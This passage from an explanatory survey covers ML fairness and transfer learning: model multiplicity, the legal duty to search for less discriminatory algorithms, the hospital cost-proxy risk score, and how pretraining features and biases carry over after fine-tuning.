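The table of true probabilities has the best possible loss but gives the worst results on both tasks, because it has no internal description of the grammar for the classifier to use. Accuracy on later tasks could also improve with more training or a larger network, even after the pretraining loss had stopped falling. On three kinds of generated text, larger models were 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points more accurate than smaller models with nearly the same loss.

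Liu, Xie and colleagues explain this by the flatness of the loss, meaning how little it rises when the network's weights change slightly. Even a perfect model cannot predict every hidden word, so each batch of text keeps changing the weights after the average loss has reached its minimum. They prove that, under certain conditions, these changes gradually move the weights towards flatter minima. In their experiments, models at flatter minima did better on later tasks.

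They also give a small example in which flatness must help. A one-layer network fills in a missing bracket in a string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It can do this by counting the brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answers. Both solutions have zero loss, but the counting solution is the flattest, and it also works on a later task of counting unmatched brackets in other strings.

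So training can be biased toward some models over others that score equally well, and this bias can be useful. This evidence comes from simplified text, on which models could get close to the lowest possible loss. Doing the same on real text would have taken too much compute in 2022.

### Choosing a fairer model with the same accuracy

Changing the kind of model can have larger effects than changing the seed. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) compared four kinds of model on eight datasets. Its fairness measure was the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the other group's rate, so 1 means equal rates. On American mortgage applications, this ratio was 0.25 for logistic regression and 0.95 for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision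 trees. On a bank's marketing data, two kinds of model were biased against younger people and two against older people. On some other datasets, all four were about equally unfair.

Gradient boosting was also the most accurate on seven of the eight datasets, and it was among the most resistant to adversarial changes. But it often did poorly when Singh and colleagues weighted the two outcomes equally, which casts some doubt on the mortgage result. Lenders had approved 93.6% of the applications, so a model that approved everyone would have 93.6% accuracy and a perfect fairness ratio of 1 without distinguishing between applicants.

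Underspecification can also be useful, because if many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose the fairest. Black, Raghavan and Barocas make this argument in *Model Multiplicity* (2022), but add that a developer who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find that model by luck. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) agrees with Rudin and Carlson that developers have to pursue properties such as fairness explicitly.

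Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong about 10% of people, they can disagree about as many as 20%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) reports that equally good models of reoffending can give widely conflicting predictions. This makes individual decisions harder to justify, because a rejected loan applicant can reasonably ask why the lender did not use an equally accurate model that would have approved them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) treats the problem as arbitrariness in how developers select models.

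More accurate models do not necessarily disagree less with each other. The largest possible disagreement falls as the error rate falls, but Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that actual disagreement can rise. Accurate models often have more complicated boundaries between classes, and small changes in training can shift these boundaries in more places. According to *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), Paes and colleagues proved in 2023 that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

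### Less discriminatory alternatives in law

American civil rights law gives this idea practical importance. As Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, cases about unintended discrimination in employment, housing and credit broadly followed three steps at that time:

1. The person bringing the case shows that a practice has a disparate impact, for instance that a lender's model approves a smaller share of black applicants.
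2. The company shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The person can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with less disparate impact.

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for such alternatives before using a model. Companies have the data and already compare many models to find the most accurate one, so comparing approval rates as well would add little work. A rejected applicant usually lacks both the data and the expertise to do this search.

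The main example is Upstart, a lender that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for black applicants than for white ones. By trying different combinations of input features and training settings, it found several models with smaller gaps. It treated these models as equivalent in performance to the original because the differences were within the margin of uncertainty. Upstart replied that the monitor's approach would make its models unacceptably less accurate, and declined to adopt it. The search took most of two years, and the two sides never agreed on how to decide whether one model performs as well as another.

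### How much room there is for a fairer model

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate when equal selection rates are possible without a loss of performance. They measure a lender's performance as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ is the relative cost of approving bad ones. Some set of decisions with equal approval rates performs at least as well as the current model whenever the model's performance is no higher than

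1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of the two groups who would repay, where b₁ > b₂.

Suppose there are two groups of 500 people, 60% of one and 40% of the other would repay, and λ is 1. The limit is then 0.8, or 90% accuracy. A perfect lender would approve 300 people in the first group and 200 in the second. Turning away 100 good borrowers from the first group would equalise the approval rates, with 100 errors among 1,000 people. A lender with 90% accuracy or less therefore cannot claim that unequal approval rates are mathematically necessary.

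But to make exactly those 100 errors, the lender would have to know who will repay. A real model has only the applicants' features to predict from, and if it already makes the best possible use of them, closing the gap generally lowers accuracy, as with the fairness violations that no choice of model can remove. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the decisions their formula allows may be impossible for any reasonable model to produce.

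Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Laufer and colleagues prove that even with full information about the population, deciding whether a fairer model with equal performance exists is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. But they show that a company with this information could efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory option.

### Finding a fairer model from finite data

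It is harder to tell from limited data whether a model is really fairer. If no two applicants are identical, it is always possible to construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. For example, the rule could approve exactly the good borrowers in a lender's old data and everyone in the new data. A sensible court would reject this rule, but a complicated neural network can do much the same thing less obviously.

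Developers normally guard against this with held-out data. Laufer and colleagues point out that there may be none left in a court case, because both sides have seen all the data. They therefore propose that a court ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to be as accurate as the original and significantly less discriminatory in future. This requires judgement, for example about whether the alternative is much more complicated.

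Picking the best of many models also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points, and a developer measures each one with an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest measured gap will typically be about 5 points, but the chosen model's gap on new applicants will still be 10.

Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search that avoids being misled in this way. They retrained a model 100 times, either on random resamples of the training data or with new seeds. They then chose the version with the smallest gap on one held-out set and measured that version's gap on another. On the Adult income data, the gap is the difference between two groups in the share predicted to be high earners. The table compares the chosen version with the average of the 100 and gives performance on the scale defined above.

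| Model on the Adult data | What changed | Change in gap | Change in performance | Chosen version also had the smallest gap on the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Resampled data | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% of searches |
| Logistic regression | Resampled data | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Resampled data | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest | Seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

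The search did reduce the gap, but mostly by small amounts. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, performance also improved slightly. The search produced no significant reduction on a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people and a very small initial gap. The chosen version had the smallest gap on the final test in at most 2% of searches, hardly better than picking one of the 100 versions at random.

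Even on the Adult dataset, a good-faith search often rejected a model that later turned out to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against penalising companies merely for considering and rejecting such a model, since that could discourage them from searching at all.

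## A hospital risk score trained to predict cost

The fairness results so far assume that the data record the outcome people care about. Often they record something related instead, such as arrests rather than crimes. A model can then have a very low loss, satisfy group calibration and still treat one group badly. The best-documented case is a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care.

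### Equal spending, unequal health

Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients who scored above the 55th.

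The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its developers trained it to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

The sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each score with what the patient then spent and how ill the patient was. They measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the patient's records.

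| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was close to group-calibrated for spending, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Diagnoses, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings all showed this difference. Long-term studies of other patients suggest that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

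Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and specialist care, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including difficulty getting transport or time away from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and differences in how doctors treat black patients.

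### A perfect predictor with the whole gap

Let H be a patient's need, measured as what the patient would spend with full access to care. Let C be recorded spending and A the patient's group. Then

C = H + U,

where U is the error in the record. If a score f is calibrated for spending within each group, people in group a with a score of s spend s on average, so their average need is

E[H | f = s, A = a] = s − E[U | f = s, A = a].

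Suppose the error averages u₁ in group 1 and u₂ in group 2 at every score. Then, at any given score, the average need in group 2 is u₁ − u₂ higher than in group 1. This gap doesn't depend on how accurate the score is. More data and better models bring excess risk towards zero, which guarantees group calibration for spending, but the gap in need then settles at u₁ − u₂, which is zero only if the error has the same average in both groups.

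Suppose each group has ten people at each of six levels of need. Everyone in group 1 gets all the care they need, and everyone in group 2 gets $2,000 less care than they need.

| Need | Spending, group 1 | Spending, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| $9,000 | $9,000 | $7,000 |
| $8,000 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| $7,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| $6,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

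A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $8,000, to people in group 1 who need $8,000 of care and people in group 2 who need $10,000 of care. If the programme has 40 places, choosing people by score fills them with 30 from group 1 and 10 from group 2. Choosing by need would take 20 from each group.

This model predicts recorded spending perfectly, so it has zero loss and satisfies both group calibration and separation for that spending. An auditor with only the spending records would therefore find nothing wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that this kind of bias is harder to detect than other kinds.

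### When fewer inputs help

Obermeyer and colleagues later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes. They advise developers to focus on the target, because an algorithm that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. This claim is a little too strong. In the example above, suppose the model's only input is a patient's level of illness, without group or past spending. It then predicts the average spending at each level, which understates every patient's need by $1,000 but still ranks patients exactly by need.

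Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a general version. Let Y be the true outcome, X the basic inputs and Z an extra input. Let g be the best prediction of the recorded target from X and Z, and h the best prediction from X alone. Then

E[(g − Y)²] − E[(h − Y)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(g, Y | X)].

If, among people with the same X, using Z raises predictions where the true outcome is lower, the covariance is negative and the developer should leave Z out. For example, if two people have the same arrest record but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person is more likely to be arrested again but probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record. If the area has little effect on behaviour, including it improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

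They also trained two models to predict spending, using a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more black patients.

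Developers usually can't run this check because they don't have the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests and had to simulate who would really reoffend. Leaving the neighbourhood out of the model helped only under some of their assumptions about crime in heavily policed areas.

### Training on a different target

Changing the target is more direct. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their target, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each score. One target was avoidable spending, which means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays.

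| Training target | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise that the three models' predictive performance varies little compared with the near doubling in the share of black patients. This somewhat understates the difference in performance, because a hospital that wanted only to find expensive patients would capture about a quarter less spending with the chronic-conditions model than with the total-spending model.

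The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the share of black patients among those the original score automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This swap uses data on illness during the year being predicted, which would not be available when a real score is calculated. The 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and the 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what retraining can achieve.

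The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. A new target that combined health with spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

The problem extends beyond one product. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that models learned the same kind of bias from national survey data.

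### Was spending a legitimate target?

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the score, replied that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). New York's regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. In a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". Optum said hospitals were supposed to combine the score with other information, especially a doctor's expertise.

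The data give little support to this second defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.83). Picking the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

The first defence, that the developers really wanted to reduce spending, is harder to dismiss. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes such developers from those who use cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that these programmes aim partly to save money, and that predicting cost was reasonable and standard in the industry. But the programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cares only about money should therefore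 choose patients by predicted avoidable spending rather than total spending. The model trained on avoidable spending selected about 50% more black patients than the one trained on total spending.

### How far to trust the new target

A count of chronic conditions also has errors, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimates the risk for every group, but particularly for black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they have less access to doctors.

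The same algebra applies to the new target. Suppose the records miss one condition in ten among white patients and one in five among black patients. Among patients with four recorded conditions, white patients then have an average of 4.4 actual conditions and black patients have an average of 5. If the real records have errors like these, Obermeyer and colleagues underestimated the original disparity, and the new score still contains some of it. The 84% reduction doesn't measure this remaining disparity, because it is also based on recorded conditions. The laboratory results don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, so they are a useful check, but only for patients who had the tests.

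There may also be no better target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes outcomes that could be measured at a price, such as detailed health needs, from those nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour. A hospital can pay for better records, but a court using a score like COMPAS has no record of undetected crimes to use instead.

When several targets are available, a developer may be able to compare them with little data. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, tested a method called AEquity on total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions. The researchers report that 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased of the three. Developers can use the method only to compare outcomes that somebody has recorded.

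### Training for the decision

Need is itself a proxy for benefit. The programme should go to the patients who would benefit most from it, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals assume these are the neediest. Benefit is harder to estimate than need, because it requires comparing how a patient would fare with and without the programme.

Even with the right target, the most accurate predictions don't always give the best decisions. Suppose a programme has one place, and two patients would gain 10 and 9 units of health from it. A model that predicts 9.4 and 9.6 is nearly right about both but picks the wrong patient. A model that predicts 14 and 12 has a squared error about 35 times as large and picks the right one. Decision-focused learning trains a model on the quality of the resulting decision. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused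 Learning*, measure this by regret:

regret = W(d*(r), r) − W(d*(r̂), r).

Here r is the true benefit of the resource to each person, r̂ is the predicted benefit, d* is the best allocation for a given set of benefits, and W is the value of an allocation. The regret is 1 for the first model above and 0 for the second.

According to earlier theory reviewed by Wang and Chen, predicting first works better when the model is flexible enough to represent the truth and data are plentiful. Otherwise the model has to make errors, and training on regret puts them where they do less harm to the decision. Wang and Chen's method reduces regret, prediction error and differences in error between groups together, because fixing one stage alone can backfire. For example, if a model underestimates how much a disadvantaged group benefits from a resource, a policy that equalises predicted benefits will give that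 group more than an equal share of the true benefits.

The largest practical test so far is in Sierra Leone, where the government used a demand-forecasting tool to distribute medicines to clinics. The tool, described in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026), gives more weight to the training examples that matter most for unmet demand. Consumption of the allocated products rose by an estimated 19% in the districts that used the tool, according to the summary published with the study's data, and the government then extended it to the whole country. The study compared these districts with ones that did not yet have the tool, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weighting and how much from having a forecast at all.

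Training on regret does not fix a bad target, because the developer has to calculate regret from recorded benefits. In the example with 40 places, if the hospital values an allocation by the recorded spending of the people it selects, the perfect predictor of spending has zero regret. But ten people who need $9,000 of care still lose their places to ten who need $8,000. Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI* calls consumption of medicines a proxy for access. This proxy has a similar weakness, because a clinic that runs out of a medicine records low consumption however many patients come for it.

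## Pretrained models on later tasks: what carries over

The hospital score was trained on patients like the ones it ranked, but many developers now start from a network that someone else pretrained on a large general dataset and adapt it to a new task with far fewer examples. The method that takes less computation is to leave the network's weights unchanged and feed its features, the numbers it computes just before its final step, into a simple classifier. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on the new task. Most of the controlled experiments on what carries over date from 2018 to 2023 and used networks that are small by current standards.

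### ImageNet accuracy and twelve other datasets

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 network designs whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They applied each design to 12 other image datasets, covering subjects such as food, flowers, aircraft and scenes, with between 2,040 and 75,750 training images. They converted accuracies to log odds, averaged them over the 12 datasets, and correlated the averages with ImageNet accuracy:

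| How the researchers used each design | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed features | 0.99 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Training from scratch on the new task | 0.55 |

The last row involves no pretraining, so its correlation shows how much the design alone contributes. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets, but only 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images.

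Pretraining sometimes improved accuracy only slightly. One of the best designs identified car models with 93.3% accuracy when pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, and 92.7% when trained from scratch. ImageNet has only ten broad kinds of car, while the car dataset has 196 makes and models.

The correlation of 0.99 also depended on how the networks were trained. Kornblith, Shlens and Le found it after retraining all of them with the same settings. When they used the developers' published versions instead, the correlation for fixed features was low and not significant. Some developers had used techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a network to give the right label slightly less than full probability. A handful of these choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one percentage point, but their effect on later tasks was as large as the difference between the best and worst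 of the 16 designs.

### Losses that improved accuracy but not the features

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) examined this effect by training ResNet-50 networks with nine objectives. Ordinary cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy, and seven of the eight alternatives were significantly better. But when the features were kept fixed, the cross-entropy networks did best on most of the eight later datasets. The table shows five of the objectives and their results on the car dataset.

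| Training objective | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, fixed features | Cars, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Penalty on large raw scores | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Cosine softmax is a version of cross-entropy that uses only the directions of the features and weights, and ignores their sizes. Class separation measures how tightly a network groups images with the same label:

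class separation = 1 − (average distance within a class / average distance overall).

The distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their features. If the average distance is 0.5 overall and 0.3 within a class, class separation is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. If the network reduces the average distance within a class to 0.1 while the overall average stays at 0.5, class separation rises to 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8.

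Packing each class's features tightly together makes ImageNet labels easier to assign, but it discards information. A network that only has to recognise a sports car can give every sports car almost the same features, which leaves a classifier built on those features little information to tell one make from another. Across the nine objectives, greater class separation went with lower average accuracy on later tasks (rank correlation −0.93).

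A second experiment changed only the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. So image classifiers, like the language models trained on artificial sentences, can do equally well in pretraining and differ widely on later tasks. The main exception was a dataset of cats and dogs, on which slightly more separation helped. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet labels, so the discarded information mattered less.

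Full fine-tuning removed nearly all of the differences on cars. The nine kinds of network differed mainly in their last few layers, which fine-tuning changes a lot. On average across the eight datasets, the best alternative was 0.2 percentage points ahead of cross-entropy, a gap that chance could explain, and the worst was about one point behind.

These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.99, which came from comparing different designs trained with the same loss. ImageNet accuracy can be relied on to choose among designs trained the same way, but raising it by changing the loss may make the features worse.

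### Adversarially trained networks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that adversarial training improved networks' performance on later tasks, even though it lowers their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They pretrained four designs with and without adversarial training and compared the best networks of each kind on 12 later datasets. The averages below are over all 12.

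| Later dataset | Fixed features: adversarial / ordinary | Full fine-tuning: adversarial / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% / 81.3% | 98.7% / 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% / 60.1% | 89.2% / 86.2% |
| Cars | 51.4% / 44.5% | 91.4% / 91.4% |
| Flowers | 92.1% / 91.8% | 96.9% / 97.1% |
| Average | 73.6% / 68.5% | 87.3% / 86.6% |

More than half of the average gain with fixed features comes from the two CIFAR datasets, whose small images must be enlarged for an ImageNet network. Enlarged images contain no fine detail, so a network that has learned to ignore small changes does not lose useful information. For most other datasets, the best limit on the attacker during pretraining was about ten times smaller than for CIFAR. After the researchers shrank all the images to CIFAR size, adversarial training had much the same effect across the datasets.

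Among networks with the same degree of robustness, ImageNet accuracy still predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. Across designs trained against the same strong attack, it accounted for 97% of the variation in fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-10. But adversarial training lowered one design's ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% and raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.1% to 97.3%. Choosing between the two versions by ImageNet accuracy alone would therefore favor the one that does worse on CIFAR-10.

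### Images that did not come from the web

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, point out that all 12 datasets in the 2018 study came from the web, as ImageNet did. They fine-tuned 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that specialists had collected for practical purposes. Over the full range, better ImageNet networks generally did better. Among those above 70%, the relationship was much weaker:

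| Dataset | Correlation | Gain per 10 points of ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 0.17 | 1.1 points |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Satellite images of land use | 0.05 | 0.0 |

The contrast with 0.99 is partly statistical, since an average over 12 datasets is less noisy than a result on one. But noise in the later accuracies alone would not flatten the slopes. On the satellite images, there was little room to improve because most networks were already above 99%. On eye disease, there was more room. Varying the training images more raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. With this and other improvements, a 50-layer network scored 0.896 and a 152-layer network of the same family scored 0.890, both below the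 0.936 that the winning entry in a public competition had scored.

Fang and colleagues also reproduced the strong correlation for CIFAR-10 with their own training methods, so the kind of dataset probably explains the difference. A network's average accuracy on the other practical datasets helped predict its accuracy on a given one, even after they controlled for ImageNet accuracy. The satellite images were again the exception.

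More recent networks show a similar weakness. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) compared 46 vision transformers on nine ecology tasks, using fixed features extracted from drone, microscope, camera-trap and other images. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in performance on these tasks, a correlation of about 0.58. Among models with ImageNet accuracy above 75%, it misranked 30%. In medical imaging experiments reported in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), using fixed features gave the worst results of all the adaptation methods tested. It ranked a random positive case above a random negative one only 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

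Longer pretraining can even make a language model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model. After instruction tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change as pretraining goes on.

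### Bias in word vectors and in applications

Many developers have hoped to make applications fairer by removing stereotypes from the pretrained model that the applications share. This would work best if bias measured inside that model predicted bias in the applications.

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this on word embeddings, an older kind of pretrained model that represents each word as a list of numbers. The usual measure of bias compares the angles between these lists. Suppose career words are on average 0.10 closer to male words than to female words, while family words are 0.05 closer to female words. The measure is the difference, 0.15, divided by the spread across words.

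The researchers made word embeddings more or less biased by removing selected sentences from the training text and by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They froze each set of embeddings and trained an application on top, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. They measured application bias as the gap between groups in either the share of true cases the application caught or the share of its detections that were right.

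Across hundreds of models, no correlation held reliably. The clearest positive correlation was for pronouns with word2vec embeddings. It disappeared with fastText, the other embedding method, which builds words from fragments, so changing one word affects others. For English hate speech, the correlation with the share of cases caught was positive when the researchers moved the word embeddings and negative when they edited the text.

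The pronoun test uses many of the same career words as the bias measure, which probably explains its better result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words from each application's own test. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) describes a measure of bias inside a language model that had correlated strongly with bias in an application when researchers calculated both on the same dataset. When calculated on a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation.

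### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, using RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They altered the pretrained model, fine-tuned it, and checked whether the resulting classifier changed. The two tasks were predicting people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

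Removing gender associations from the pretrained model made almost no difference to the occupation classifier. Surgeons whose biographies used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies used "she", however strongly the researchers applied the correction. A network with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of disparities across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), although its accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model.

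Across occupations, bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it, with a coefficient of 0.43. The fine-tuning data explained most of this correlation, because biographies on the web contain many of the same stereotypes as the pretraining text. When an occupation's share of "she" biographies was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's rates of correct classification was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this ratio.

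Yet balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies barely changed the disparities either. The share of each pronoun seems to reflect how biographies describe men and women, and balancing the numbers doesn't change those descriptions.

Pretraining mattered when the fine-tuning data contained no information about a group. The researchers deleted every fine-tuning comment that mentioned certain identity terms. A network without pretraining lost its usual pattern of false alarms about those groups, but RoBERTa kept it almost completely (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). RoBERTa classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic, presumably because of how the word appears in its pretraining text.

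Other ways of reducing bias beforehand may work better. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that the reduction can last if a developer first fine-tunes the model on another task with an objective that penalises bias. This changes weights throughout the network, whereas Steed and colleagues' correction removed a few directions from the model's word representations.

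### How an association survives fine-tuning

A linear classifier shows why missing data can preserve a bias. Let w be its weights, x the features of a training example, y the label and p the predicted probability. Each step of fine-tuning with log loss changes the weights by a multiple of

(p − y) × x.

If a feature is zero in every fine-tuning example, its weight doesn't change during fine-tuning. Suppose a pretrained classifier treats the presence of people as a sign of a dog, with a weight of 2, and the developer fine-tunes it on pictures of dogs and cats without people. The weight stays at 2, so a cat whose other features give a score of −1 gets a score of +1 when its owner is in the picture, and the classifier labels it a dog. More generally, if there are fewer examples than features, some combinations of weights keep their pretrained values, just as the difference between red and blue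 boxes kept its starting value.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) make this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* and test it on deep networks. They pretrained a network on photographs in which dogs, but not cats, appeared with people, then fine-tuned it on photographs with no people at all. The final network was still highly sensitive to people, whether they kept the pretrained features fixed or fine-tuned the whole network. They found the same when they took a network that had learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones, and fine-tuned it on a balanced set of young and old women.

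Adding balanced data helps only if the network can change enough to use it. Salman, Jain and colleagues put a yellow square on some of ImageNet's dog images, so that the network learned to rely on the square. They then fine-tuned on data in which the square appeared at random. Full fine-tuning removed the reliance, but training a new classifier on fixed features did not remove it completely. The age classifier with fixed features also stayed biased after the researchers added equal numbers of young and old men.

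The researchers created or amplified the biases in these experiments, but ordinary ImageNet networks have similar ones. For example, they associate yellow circles with tennis balls. After such a network was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, adding a yellow circle to an image still skewed its predictions. The circle did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

Steed and colleagues' results conflict with these less than they first appear to. Their fine-tuning data were full of stereotypes, which largely determined the outcome whatever the pretrained model contained. When they deleted the relevant comments, the old associations survived, as in Salman, Jain and colleagues' experiment with dogs. The latter also found that the number of dogs with a yellow square had no clear effect on how strongly the network relied on it after fine-tuning. A bias can therefore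 persist even though its size before fine-tuning is a poor guide to its size afterwards. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' correlations measure the relationship between those two sizes.

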